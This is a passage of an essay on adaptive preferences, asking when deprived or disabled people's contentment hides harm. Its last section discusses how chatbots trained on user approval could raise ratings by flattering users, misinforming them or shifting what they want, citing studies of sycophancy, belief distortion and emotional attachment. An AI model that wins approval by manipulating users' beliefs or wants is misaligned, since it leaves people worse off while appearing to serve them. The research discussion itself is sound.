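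These experiments show that people can come to favour a limit because it is certain, even when the limit itself hasn't changed. But they mostly measured what fairly comfortable North Americans said, within minutes or days, about mild restrictions such as speed limits. They can't show whether the effect occurs in someone who has had too little food for twenty years, or how large it would be.

### Do disadvantaged people defend the system?

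According to system justification theory, people want to believe that their society is fair, and this wish conflicts with the interests of anyone the society treats badly. In the strongest version of the theory, the conflict is most painful for people at the bottom, who therefore defend the system more than people at the top do. Jost, Pelham and colleagues (2003) tested this with five national surveys in the United States in *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance on behalf of the system*. Among other results, low-income people were more likely than high-income people to think that large differences in pay are necessary to make people work hard.

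Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, repeated the test with far more data, drawn from two long-running American surveys and an international survey that together covered more than 150,000 people. He compared groups by income, education and other markers of status. On average, low-status people saw the system as less legitimate than high-status people did, or practically equally legitimate. He also used countries' levels of inequality and civil liberties to test whether the predicted pattern appeared where it should be strongest. The evidence was weak, absent or contrary to the theory.

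*Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* (Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues, 2020) later found the same pattern in new data from 12,788 people in 66 samples from 30 countries. People who placed themselves higher in society also saw it as more legitimate, though the strength of the link varied.

Exceptions may depend on what people are judging. In a New Zealand survey of 6,162 people, Asians and Pacific Islanders thought relations between ethnic groups were fairer than Europeans did, despite having lower status. But they did not support the political system as a whole more than Europeans did, and Māori supported it least. Many Asian and Pacific New Zealanders are immigrants, who may have been comparing New Zealand with another country.

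An answer that sounds like support for the system may express dissatisfaction with it. For example, a cleaner who agrees that hard work should pay off may be complaining about her wages. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) found that Americans of every status endorsed the country's ideals more as a standard it ought to meet than as a description of it. People of low status were more likely to notice the gap between ideals and results, and to be dissatisfied.

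Brandt's results are strong evidence against the claim that the disadvantaged defend the system more than anyone else. They are much weaker evidence against Sen's claim, which was only that many deprived people accept their position. If 60% of the rich and 50% of the poor thought their society was fair, the strong version of system justification theory would be wrong, but half of the poor would still accept an arrangement that harms them.

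### Expecting what one has had

Wanting less can also mean expecting less. *Are One Man's Rags Another Man's Riches?* (Burchardt, 2005) used ten years of data from the British Household Panel Survey to examine whether people judge their finances by what they used to have. It compared people with the same current income but different past incomes, adjusting for changes in family size and disability and for differences in how individuals use the satisfaction scale.

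Three people might each have £15,000 a year, where one has had that amount for nine years, one used to have £25,000, and one used to have £10,000. If they all judged their income against what they used to have and never got used to a change, the person whose income had fallen would be the least satisfied and the person whose income had risen the most. If they had all got used to £15,000, they would be equally satisfied.

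Over the longer periods, Burchardt found that people whose incomes had fallen were less satisfied than people whose incomes had been steady, while people whose incomes had risen were no more satisfied than those with steady incomes. She concluded that people adapt more to a rise in income than to a fall. From one year to the next, people whose incomes had just risen were, oddly, less satisfied than people whose incomes had not changed. Burchardt did not consider the short-term results firm evidence of adaptation.

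Burchardt's long-run results imply that someone who has recently become poor will be less satisfied with her finances than someone equally poor who has never had more. Using satisfaction to decide who needs help would therefore favour the first woman, although the second has gone without for longer. The results don't show that people who have always been poor are as satisfied as people who have always been rich, because Burchardt compared people with the same income. She also concluded that actual circumstances do influence satisfaction.

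But the asymmetry may not be real. *People do not adapt* (2020) used German data from 1984 to 2015 and British data from 1996 to 2017, and found no adaptation to income. It traced the apparent adaptation in earlier studies to household size, which lowered satisfaction slightly at first and much more over the years. Burchardt adjusted for changes in family size, but perhaps not for an effect that grew over time. She also studied satisfaction with finances, while the newer study measured satisfaction with life, so the two do not directly contradict each other. Both found that people who lose income remain less satisfied, as did the German study of poverty.

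### What cable television changed

If deprived people want little because they have never seen anyone live differently, showing them other lives should change what they say. Cable television did this on a large scale in rural India, where many programmes showed city families in which women worked, spent money and argued with their husbands. Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, followed women in 180 villages over three years, during which 21 of the villages got cable for the first time.

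Interviewers described several situations and asked whether a husband would be justified in beating his wife in each. After villages got cable television, women accepted beating in fewer situations, and fewer wanted their next child to be a boy. Women also reported more say over their own lives. More girls enrolled in school, and women had fewer children, mostly because they waited longer between births. Jensen and Oster calculated that some of these changes were as large as the difference associated with about five more years of education.

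Cable companies do not pick villages at random, and a village that is already changing may be a better market. Jensen and Oster argued that, before cable arrived, attitudes had not been changing faster in the villages that later got it. But only 21 villages got cable, so a few unusual ones could have influenced the result.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones reanalysed the same data in *All You Need is Cable TV?* and reproduced most of the findings. They also found errors in how the original study measured school enrolment, and the effect on tolerance of violence shrank when they combined the questions in a way they thought fitted the theory better. Most importantly, cable had no effect on women without any education, whom Sen's argument is mostly about. Perhaps these women watched less, did not follow the language of the programmes, or could not imagine the lives on the screen as their own.

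It is also unclear whether the other women changed their views or only their answers. A woman who had thought beating was normal may have come to see it as wrong, or she may have always thought it wrong and learnt from television that it was acceptable to say so to an interviewer. The survey recorded only what women reported. The fall in births is evidence that women's behaviour changed as well as their answers, but it concerns family size and is little evidence of what they thought about violence.

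### Agarwal's reply to Sen

The economist Bina Agarwal argued that people who seem to accept their situation are often only keeping quiet about it. In *"Bargaining" and Gender Relations* (1997), she took up Sen's claim that Indian women often do not think in terms of their own interests, and so become accomplices in the inequality that harms them. She replied that "compliance need not imply complicity." Agarwal agreed with Sen that inequality can exist without protest, but she thought it equally wrong to infer that women who don't protest are not questioning their position.

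Her evidence consists of things women do without their husbands' knowledge. Bangladeshi women told researchers about a neighbour who stored rice in another woman's house, and about others who hid savings in bamboo poles or under piles of cloth. In north-western Pakistan, wives secretly sold household grain, which they considered payment for their work and their husbands considered theft. Women in Sri Lanka who made rope and matting from coconut fibre hid their money in several places, so that after a beating they could reveal one hiding place and keep the rest.

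Some of the resistance was about food and housework. Women held secret picnics with friends, or pretended to be possessed by spirits and demanded dishes that their families would otherwise have denied them. In Bangladesh, wives served their husbands' friends tea without milk to discourage them from coming back. A north Indian peasant woman complained that women had to cast their eyes down when the men came home because they had no sick leave and no money of their own, though to an outsider she would have seemed to accept her place.

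Women's seemingly altruistic choices can also have a practical reason. Many women in South Asia give up their claim to inherited land in favour of their brothers, whose support a married woman may need if her husband dies or throws her out. A good relationship with them may be worth more to her than a field that she cannot easily farm alone. Agarwal notes that more Bangladeshi women have begun to claim their land as families have become less willing to support their sisters. On her account, these women may want the same security that their mothers sought by giving up their claims.

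She makes a similar argument about sons. Women in northern South Asia often feed their sons better than their daughters. She asks why, if this were self-sacrifice, women would sacrifice themselves so selectively. A son can support his widowed mother and deal with the outside world for her, while a daughter usually marries into another household.

Agarwal's examples show that many obedient wives were neither content nor confused, but they don't show how common this was, because anthropologists report the picnics and hidden savings they find and not the households where nothing was hidden. She accepts that women who oppose men's violence and control of money sometimes still believe ideas that benefit men, such as that child care is women's responsibility. A woman could hide her earnings for years and still think it natural for her daughter to leave school.

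Some of Agarwal's own evidence also fits Sen's account. She quotes women in Bangladesh who had joined groups run by BRAC, an organisation that lends to the rural poor. They said they now earned money and that village elders had stopped abusing them, as she would expect. But one also said that before joining, they had not known their rights to rations and medical services. Sen listed such ignorance among the reasons deprived people do not complain.

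The disagreement has practical consequences. If women do not know that they deserve better, education and discussion should come first. Agarwal thinks that most already know, and that they need land, jobs and organisations that give them some power to act. The widows of Singur, almost none of whom reported poor health in 1944, could fit either account, because nobody recorded what they said to one another.

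### Private answers, exit and new options

Researchers can reduce the pressure to give a safe answer by hiding who gave it. In a list experiment, they read half of the women three harmless statements and ask only how many each woman agrees with. The other half hear the same three plus a fourth, such as "a husband is sometimes right to beat his wife". If the first half agree with 1.4 statements on average and the second half with 1.8, about 40% of the women accept beating, and no interviewer knows which ones. If 60% say yes when asked directly, about a third of those yes answers were given only because they seemed safe.

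Interviewing a woman in private can show that she has been keeping quiet, and sometimes that she is resigned. It can't show that her preference has really changed, because she would then give the same answer even to her closest friend. A private answer that matches her public one therefore rules out fear as an explanation, but she may have adapted, learnt from experience or always felt that way. Agarwal preferred longer methods, such as living in the village and listening to women talk among themselves, partly because many women won't trust a stranger's promise of secrecy.

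People's willingness to leave is another kind of evidence, since Kaiser and Oswald found that leaving tends to follow low ratings. But when people would lose a lot by leaving, researchers learn much less from their staying than they would from their leaving. Agarwal cites the economist Albert Hirschman's point that if a group punishes members who leave, they will avoid even threatening to leave. An Indian woman who breaks with her village may lose loans, help with arranging her children's marriages and access to the well, so she might detest the rules and never mention leaving.

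What people do when an option comes within reach is more revealing. Suppose a garment factory opens near a village where women have always said that they prefer to work at home. If half of them apply in the first week, most of those applicants probably already wanted paid work. If few apply at first and the number grows over several years, as early workers come home with wages and stories, the wish was probably new. Preparations can show whether the wish came before the opportunity. If a woman takes the job with savings she has hidden for five years, she wanted independence before the factory opened.

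Timing is less helpful when an opportunity and new ideas arrive together, as when women in the BRAC groups gained income, information and allies at about the same time. Cable television is easier to interpret because it gave women no land or wages. The change in their answers suggests that they either learnt something or felt freer to speak, and a list experiment before and after cable arrived could have helped to distinguish the two.

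The choices of women who ignore a new opportunity are the hardest to interpret. The women may have tried factory work and disliked it, or they may doubt that the factory will pay them. An adaptive preference can also outlast the limits that caused it. A woman who talked herself out of wanting to go to school at fifteen may not want to go at fifty, even if a free school opens next door. Her staying away would not show that she had never wanted to go.

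## How to tell contentment that tracks well-being from contentment that hides harm

Even if a researcher could prove that a village woman stopped wanting to go to school because her parents had ruled it out, that would not show that she is worse off for not wanting it. She may have built a good life around other things, and people everywhere drop wishes they cannot fulfil. Philosophers disagree about when such a change gives others a reason to discount what she says, and the researcher would need different evidence for each of their answers.

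### Four accounts of what goes wrong

Elster distrusts adaptive preferences because they form through a process that the person neither controls nor notices, so they are not really her own. To separate them from preferences that people acquire by learning, he asks whether they would reverse if circumstances changed. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum gives Elster's example of someone who prefers the city while living in the city and the country while living in the country. Someone who had learnt about both would probably keep her preference when she moved. As a shortcut, Elster argues that if someone wants to do a thing, and is free both to do it and not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped her want.

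An advantage of this account is that the researcher only needs to know the woman's history, not judge whether school is good for her. But a preference can pass both checks and still be adaptive. The woman who talked herself out of school at fifteen is free to go at fifty, but her preference has not reversed.

His account is also too broad. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people with such ambitions adjust them to what they can achieve, without deciding to. She thinks this adjustment is often good, but *Sour Grapes* would seem to count it as a loss of autonomy.

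*Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) tries to repair Elster's account by blaming covert influence, which the person herself is necessarily unaware of. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he knew that he thought so only because they hung too high. Someone who sets out to want less knows what she is doing, so the resulting preference is her own. This explains what is wrong with the fox's preference, but it doesn't help much with Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker, who was underpaid even though little seems to have been hidden from her. She knew that women earned less than men and thought that nothing would change it.

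Nussbaum judges a preference by what it gives up. She holds that people have a right to certain central goods, including health and bodily integrity. When a society settles its basic principles, she would give no weight to a habit of going without one of these goods, but she would count a habit of wanting it, even if that habit were equally unthinking. Her best argument concerns videos that SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, made to show poor women what others like them had done. If the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day, or to believe they were made for physical abuse, nobody would call the change in their preferences progress. Since raising awareness could have led women either way, the new preferences must be better because of what the women now want.

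Using a list of goods raises the question of who writes it. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) describes a vicious circle that Nussbaum's method seems to create. She develops the list through discussion among people whose preferences are reliable, but she counts preferences as reliable only if they favour what is on the list, so anyone who disagrees is excluded. The paper proposes that others should take a person's rejection of a good seriously if she has had that good. A woman who enters a religious order after a comfortable life can then reject comfort with some authority, but a woman who rejects it because her society never allowed her any cannot. This breaks the circle, but it means that when a society decides what everyone should have, it ignores the people who have been deprived all their lives.

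The paper argues that this drawback is acceptable because a preference can mislead others in two ways, either about what is good for the person or about what justice entitles her to. A Bengal widow with no prospect of more food may eat little so that her son, who will support her later, can eat well. Given her options, this may be the best thing she can do, so her preference is a fair guide to her interests. A health service would still be wrong to spend less on widows because they asked for less. The fox who stops wanting the grapes he cannot reach would be better off if he wanted them and got them, but nobody owes him any. Much of the argument about whether to trust contented people becomes easier once it is clear whether their contentment is being used to judge how well off they are or what they are owed.

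The philosopher Serene Khader also thinks that deprived people usually choose sensibly. Her *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), as quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives three criteria for an adaptive preference. It must be inconsistent with basic flourishing, it must have formed in conditions that do not help people flourish, and it must be one that people might be persuaded to change if they examined it and lived in better conditions.

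Khader warns outsiders not to mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation, or a choice between bad options for a preference. One of her examples is a woman who cares about her health but risks HIV infection because she needs her husband's income and fears he will be violent if she refuses sex. Khader's account is the easiest of the four to test, because her third condition predicts what people will do when their circumstances improve.

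The same condition also weakens the definition, because it excludes someone whose subordination has shaped her so deeply that she would defend it even after years of freedom, although hers would be the most complete adaptation. Khader admits that people who really do not prefer to flourish are the difficult cases for her theory. The reviewer objects that if the woman who risks infection is choosing rationally, the problem lies in her options rather than her preferences, and it is unclear why anyone should call those preferences adaptive.

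The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many of the preferences that others dismiss as sour grapes. He thinks it is often rational to want what one can have, and he separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person stands by them on reflection. If she does, she has reason to pursue them. This test leaves the decision to the person herself, and the retired opera hopeful easily passes it because she looks back and is glad she became a philosopher.

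But the conditions that shaped a preference may also shape the reflection. Nussbaum quotes a Rabindranath Tagore story whose narrator explains that neglect does not seem unjust to people with low self-regard, and so does not hurt them. A woman with low self-regard could reflect for a long time and still endorse her neglect. Bruckner accepts that not just any reflection will do, since people can endorse plainly inconsistent preferences, but he thinks full information about every alternative is too much to require. How much a woman must know before her endorsement counts is still unsettled.

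### Barnes's charge of circularity

Disability is the hardest case for these accounts because disabled people often reflect on their lives and stand by them. Barnes first replied to critics who call this contentment adaptive in her 2009 paper *Disability and Adaptive Preference*, and she developed the reply in *The Minority Body*.

On the view she takes from Sen and Nussbaum, a preference is adaptive if it results from limited options and is for something worse. Limited options alone aren't enough, because then men's contentment with never being pregnant would also be adaptive. So a critic who calls a disabled person's contentment adaptive also has to claim that a disabled life is worse, but whether it is worse is the question that the person's testimony was supposed to help settle.

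Campbell and Stramondo, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, agree that critics beg the question if they call disabled people's contentment adaptive by assuming that a disabled life is worse. But they worry that the same objection applies to defenders, who seem to need the assumption that a disabled life is not worse in order to call the contentment non-adaptive. On this reasoning, neither side could use disabled people's testimony.

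That goes too far, because people usually believe what others say about their own lives unless they have a reason not to. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, gives some support to this default. The psychological processes that would lead disabled people to overrate their lives also operate in everyone else. A critic who thinks adaptation discredits a blind man's contentment should therefore doubt her own contentment too.

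Marsh doesn't think that the default covers everything a disabled person might say. He distinguishes three claims:

- "I value being disabled."
- "My disability does not make me worse off."
- "Disabled people in general are not worse off."

A deaf woman is very well placed to make the first claim. If she has never heard anything, her experience gives weaker support to the second, because she can't know from it how she would have felt about a hearing life. To make the third, she would have to know about many other people, and they disagree. Marsh quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, whose brittle-bone condition means that the weight of a laptop can break a bone. Dollar does not hate her life, but she does hate her disability.

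Barnes's argument works only where it is an open question whether the condition is bad. We know that severe malnutrition damages the body without asking the women near Mahabubnagar whether they liked their lives. Barnes herself would distrust the preferences of kidnap victims and abused spouses, because those preferences arise from other people's wrongdoing. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that autonomy-based and well-being-based accounts would both reject blanket claims that adaptation has distorted disabled people's judgments of their lives. We therefore need to look for independent evidence case by case.

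### Five tests

Observed indicators give the clearest warning when they contradict what people say about the same thing. If a woman calls her health good but her blood pressure is dangerously high, or a contented group dies ten years younger than its neighbours, their contentment is hiding harm. If measurements and answers agree, there is reason to trust the answers on that subject. Researchers can also choose the wrong measure. A walking test gives a low score to a wheelchair user who gets everywhere she wants to go, because somebody decided beforehand that walking matters, which repeats Barnes's circularity. Death rates are the safest indicator, since almost everyone agrees that dying young is bad.

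Sampling a person's mood repeatedly can reveal that someone who reports being content is often miserable. A woman who rates her life 8 but feels low at most of the moments when researchers ask her is not doing as well as her rating suggests. If her mood is good, her contentment is probably sincere. But good mood is evidence about feelings and little else. Sen's satisfied poor man would pass this test every day, and so might someone whose illness has no symptoms. The most miserable people may also refuse to take part.

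People who have lived in both conditions can compare them from experience. Contentment with a condition looks more trustworthy if those who left it say it was no worse than what came after, and less so if nearly all of them are relieved to be out. Marsh grants that a deaf woman who used to hear, and who says that deafness is no worse, deserves more belief than one deaf from birth. Even so, the painful process of losing her hearing may have harmed her in ways that being deaf does not, which would distort her comparison. Memory can also be unreliable, as the colostomy patients showed, and those who leave a condition may be the ones who suffered most in it. If 20 of 100 unhappy wives leave and all 20 are glad, we still know little about how the other 80 would feel if they left.

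Under Khader's definition, the test is what people choose when they have a real option and accurate information about it. Contentment that lasts after a fair chance to leave, especially after people have tried the alternative, deserves trust. How fast people leave helps distinguish resignation and silence from a preference that really changed, as with the village school and the garment factory. The test can mislead when costs or doubts keep people where they are, or when the information is really persuasion. Nussbaum's point about the videos applies here, because a campaign could also talk women out of good lives.

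People's choices can also conflict with their contentment without showing that the contentment is false. In the title of their 2011 survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, Bruno and colleagues described a happy majority and a miserable minority. Yet according to Marsh, 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Some of the happy respondents may have been among them, but a person can enjoy her life without wanting doctors to prolong it.

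The last test is whether someone gains from a person's contentment and controls what she knows. A husband who benefits from his wife's obedience and decides whom she may visit has the motive and the means to keep her content. If nobody benefits from a woman's contentment, and she has heard from women who live differently, there is less reason for suspicion. This test suits covert influence because she can't report a cause she doesn't know about, but others may be able to trace it.

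Contentment that benefits someone else does not necessarily hide harm, however. A hospital benefits when its patients do not complain, and their treatment may still be excellent. Contentment can also hide harm when no one else benefits, because people can be ignorant without anybody having arranged it. Nussbaum's account of the women near Mahabubnagar mentions no one who set out to keep them from knowing that they were malnourished. The test is better for judging how much to rely on people's answers than for showing how well their lives are going.

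### The tests applied to five cases

In the table, "doubt" means a result gives reason to think the contented answer leaves out a harm, and "trust" means it supports the answer. "Split" means the evidence points both ways. "Missing" means none of the studies behind the case ran the test.

| Case | Observed indicators | Momentary mood | People who have known both conditions | Choices when options or information arrive | Who gains and controls information |
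|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal widows, 1944 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Doubt, by inference: their households saved food and medical costs |
| Long-term poverty | Doubt: much undiagnosed illness | Missing | Doubt: newly poor Germans stayed less satisfied. Missing for people who were always poor | Doubt: better houses raised satisfaction, though much of the gain faded | Split: some employers gain, but poverty often needs no one's concealment |
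| Dialysis | Split: serious illness, but patients know about it | Trust: close to healthy people's, in a small sample | Missing | Doubt: many would give up years of life for working kidneys | Trust: patients know what they lack |
| Disability from birth | Split: early death in some conditions, while other measures assume the answer | Missing | Missing, and for many conditions impossible | Split: some people reject a cure and others hate their condition | Missing |
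| Acceptance of domestic violence | Doubt: beating injures people, though surveys of attitudes did not record injuries | Missing | Doubt: Vasanti, a single case | Split: fewer women accepted beating once cable television came, but uneducated women did not change | Doubt: husbands gain and may control money and contacts |

The widows' row is almost empty, although theirs is the most famous case in the literature. Nussbaum adds that none of them called her health "indifferent", a vaguer word than "ill" and an easier one to choose. This makes the contrast with the widowers more striking but doesn't show how ill anyone was. (She also gives 45.6% for the widowers, where others give 48.5%.) The figures still support Sen's practical conclusion that such answers were not a good reason to send doctors to the widowers first. They can't show whether the widows were deceived about their health, afraid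 to complain, or choosing to go hungry for their children's sake.

In long-term poverty, the available tests mostly agree. Better houses still benefited people after much of the gain in satisfaction faded, because a dry floor is useful even when its owner has stopped noticing it. Evidence is missing on the feelings of people who have always been poor. Sampling their moods would show how their days feel, but not what they might have wanted.

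The dialysis results differ because mood and the willingness to give up years of life for a cure measure different things. The patients' moods are a reason not to dismiss their lives as not worth living, but their willingness to give up years for healthy kidneys is still a reason to offer transplants. Neither result shows that the patients are deceiving themselves. Their contentment would not count as an adaptive preference in Elster's sense, because they still want healthy kidneys.

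For disability from birth, the tests are weak, and better surveys can't fully fix them. There is no earlier life to compare with, and many of the obvious measurements assume that an unusual body is a worse one. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* suggests a useful distinction between two kinds of impairment. Deaf people can use their senses and communicate, and according to the paper they lose central goods mainly because other people organise schools and jobs around hearing. Chronic pain and severe paralysis take away central goods whatever society does. An impairment can change from one kind to the other. Someone who cannot walk may lack the central good of mobility until she has a wheelchair, after which she is limited mostly by buildings without ramps.

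Under that distinction, we should accept both a deaf adult's statement that she values her life and her complaint that her school failed to teach her. Someone in chronic pain who says she is happy may also be telling the truth, but that is no reason to withhold pain relief, which most people in her position would presumably accept. Early deaths among people born with spina bifida are likewise a reason to improve treatment, however content the survivors are.

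The evidence against taking contentment at face value is strongest for domestic violence, though it is thinner than one might expect. Vasanti, whom Nussbaum interviewed, stayed in an abusive marriage for years before leaving, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. While she was married, she thought the abuse was painful and bad, but she saw it as part of women's lot, and it did not occur to her that her husband was violating her rights. She still felt the harm, but had adapted her sense of what she could claim. If many women are like her, a survey that asks whether beating is justified will count as acceptance what is mostly resignation.

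Outsiders' opinions of a woman who endures domestic violence don't show whether her contentment reflects well-being. *Adaptive Preferences* surveys lay people's views of such a woman, so it is evidence about the respondents, who may well judge her harshly for staying without knowing what she would face if she left.

Khader's warning about mistaking constraint for preference matters most here. A wife with no income and no family to return to may be right that staying is the least bad of her options, even though the violence keeps harming her. Teaching her that she has rights, without giving her anywhere to go, could leave her more unhappy, and in more danger if she protests. A refuge and a wage would make it safer for her to act on what she already thinks. They would also test her acceptance more fairly, because she could leave without risking destitution.

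## Contentment when AI systems shape wants and measure satisfaction

Vasanti's husband gained from her acceptance, but nothing in Nussbaum's account suggests that he measured it. Companies that develop AI chatbots, by contrast, measure people's approval. They collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train their systems to give answers that people approve of. The chatbot often supplies the information that people use to decide whether they approve of its answers.

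An AI assistant could raise a person's life satisfaction rating in four ways. If a tenant lives in a damp flat, the assistant could help her get the damp repaired, which changes her circumstances. It could tell her, wrongly, that damp is harmless, which changes her information. It could lead her to care less about her home, which changes what she wants. Or it could ask for her rating straight after a cheerful conversation, which changes only her answer. If the developer trains the assistant on the rating alone, training reinforces whichever of these raises the rating most.

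Suppose each unit of the assistant's effort adds 0.05 points to her life satisfaction if it goes to improving her life, and 0.1 points if it goes to lowering her expectations. If she starts at 6, ten units raise her score to 6.5 if they all go to improving her life, 6.75 if they are split equally, and 7 if they all go to lowering her expectations. The last option gives the highest score, but it does nothing about the damp and leaves her life no better.

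If repairs raised the score more per unit spent, the same training would favour them. Hedonic adaptation makes that less likely. If the tenant's gain faded by 60%, as the slum families' gain from new houses seems to have done, the ten units spent on improving her life would leave her score at 6.2. Her lowered expectations might also rise again, but an assistant that talks to her every day could keep lowering them.

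These numbers are invented, and developers usually train chatbots on people's approval of answers, not on life satisfaction. The example shows what the score would favour, but chatbots may act differently.

### Whose wants should do the scoring

In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a system built to satisfy people's future preferences would act to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, formalized this argument in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

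AI researchers often describe a system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world (S), the actions the system can take (A), a rule for how each action changes the state (T), and a reward function (R) that scores each step. Using a single reward function means assuming that people's wants never change. Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of cognitive states that a person can be in. Each state θ has its own reward function, and T now covers how each action changes the person as well as the world. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges a step, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. A new want, a false belief and a scale shift all count as changes in θ.

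In one of their examples, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores 100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original views. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0 and there are ten steps.

| Wants that score each step | Exposing Bob at all ten steps | Leaving Bob alone | Higher score |
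|---|---|---|---|
| The ones he has at that step | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 | Exposing him |
| The ones he has at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 0 | Exposing him |
| The ones he had at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | 0 | Leaving him alone |

The total in the top row is U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), where t counts the steps. Replacing θₜ with Bob's final or initial cognitive state gives the totals in the other rows. Recommender systems that maximise clicks come close to the top row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Ordinary chatbot training is more like the middle row, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds.

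Scoring by Bob's initial wants protects him only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would score highest by keeping him one. Likewise, a system scored only by the initial wants of the women near Mahabubnagar would not have scored higher for telling them they were malnourished.

Another possible safeguard is to train systems to plan only a step or two ahead. Exposing Bob produces a net gain only at the third step, when the total reaches −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. But other kinds of influence produce a gain immediately. Clickbait brings more clicks today but loses the user's trust later, so training systems to plan further ahead would discourage it.

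Carroll and colleagues also prove a result for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and the change from one to the other is permanent. If she would give higher ratings on average after the change than she ever would before it, a system that scores by her current wants and plans far enough ahead will score highest by changing her. This applies to a tenant who has permanently stopped minding the damp, if the assistant could never have made her equally satisfied while she minded it.

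They compare eight ways of scoring and find a weakness in each. The most cautious lets the system act only if every version of the person would judge the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. Bob's two versions disagree, so the system must not act. The same rule would stop a teacher from giving a lesson whenever one possible version of the pupil judged it worse than no lesson.

The scores also cannot show whether an influence is good, so people have to judge that themselves. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence looks desirable. For example, if a child hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, most people would side with the child's later view. Nussbaum made a similar point about the SEWA videos.

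The result depends on the invented scores too. If Bob had lost 1,000 points at the first exposure, nine later gains of 100 would not have made up for it. Only experiments can show whether real chatbots win approval by making people worse off.

### Flattering answers and higher ratings

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted against the writer of every post, but the models cleared the writer of blame in 51% of cases on average. Some of the forum's votes may have been wrong, but probably not half of them.

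Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version took the user's side about as often as commercial chatbots do, and the other did not. On scales from 1 to 7, users of the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, such as by apologising. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Another 804 people, who read about hypothetical conflicts, showed the same pattern, with larger effects on their judgments of who was right.

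This experiment had no comparison group that went without a conversation. Part of the difference between the two versions may therefore come from the second making people less certain, in which case the experiment overstates the effect of flattery. It also recorded what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. Even so, a developer who kept whichever version users rated higher would keep the one that left them less willing to reconcile.

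Ratings from everyday use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where the two lead authors worked. The conversations came from one week in December 2025, and the classifiers looked for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for software development.

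Sharma and colleagues classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and to those in which they seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. But approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values or taken on a moral judgment that was not really theirs, and in many of these cases they said they regretted it.

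Approval therefore registered harm that users recognised and missed harm that they did not, much as surveys in India missed undiagnosed high blood pressure.

This evidence is weak in places because people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The classifiers were themselves Claude models, although in a check their ratings were within one severity level of human raters' more than 95% of the time.

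Developers also rarely train on raw thumbs-up ratings alone. They often train a preference model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot on its scores. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over users' judgments. Picking the answers it scored highest did not make answers that took over users' judgments much more or less common. The preference model thus favoured harmful answers less than the users' ratings suggested, but it did little to reduce them.

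### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

People's approval can also change as the novelty wears off. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,028 British adults. Participants were randomly assigned a version of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and a topic, either personal matters or British politics. They talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

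At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. The warmest version was less appealing than a moderately warm one.

People's attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, those with warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their sadness grew over the month, but much of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary reluctance to say goodbye.

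Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it, and 23% of the participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern.

The warm versions improved people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than the cold ones, but this advantage also shrank. After four weeks, the groups did not differ in emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being. The margin of error was about 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the study was large enough to detect even a small average effect.

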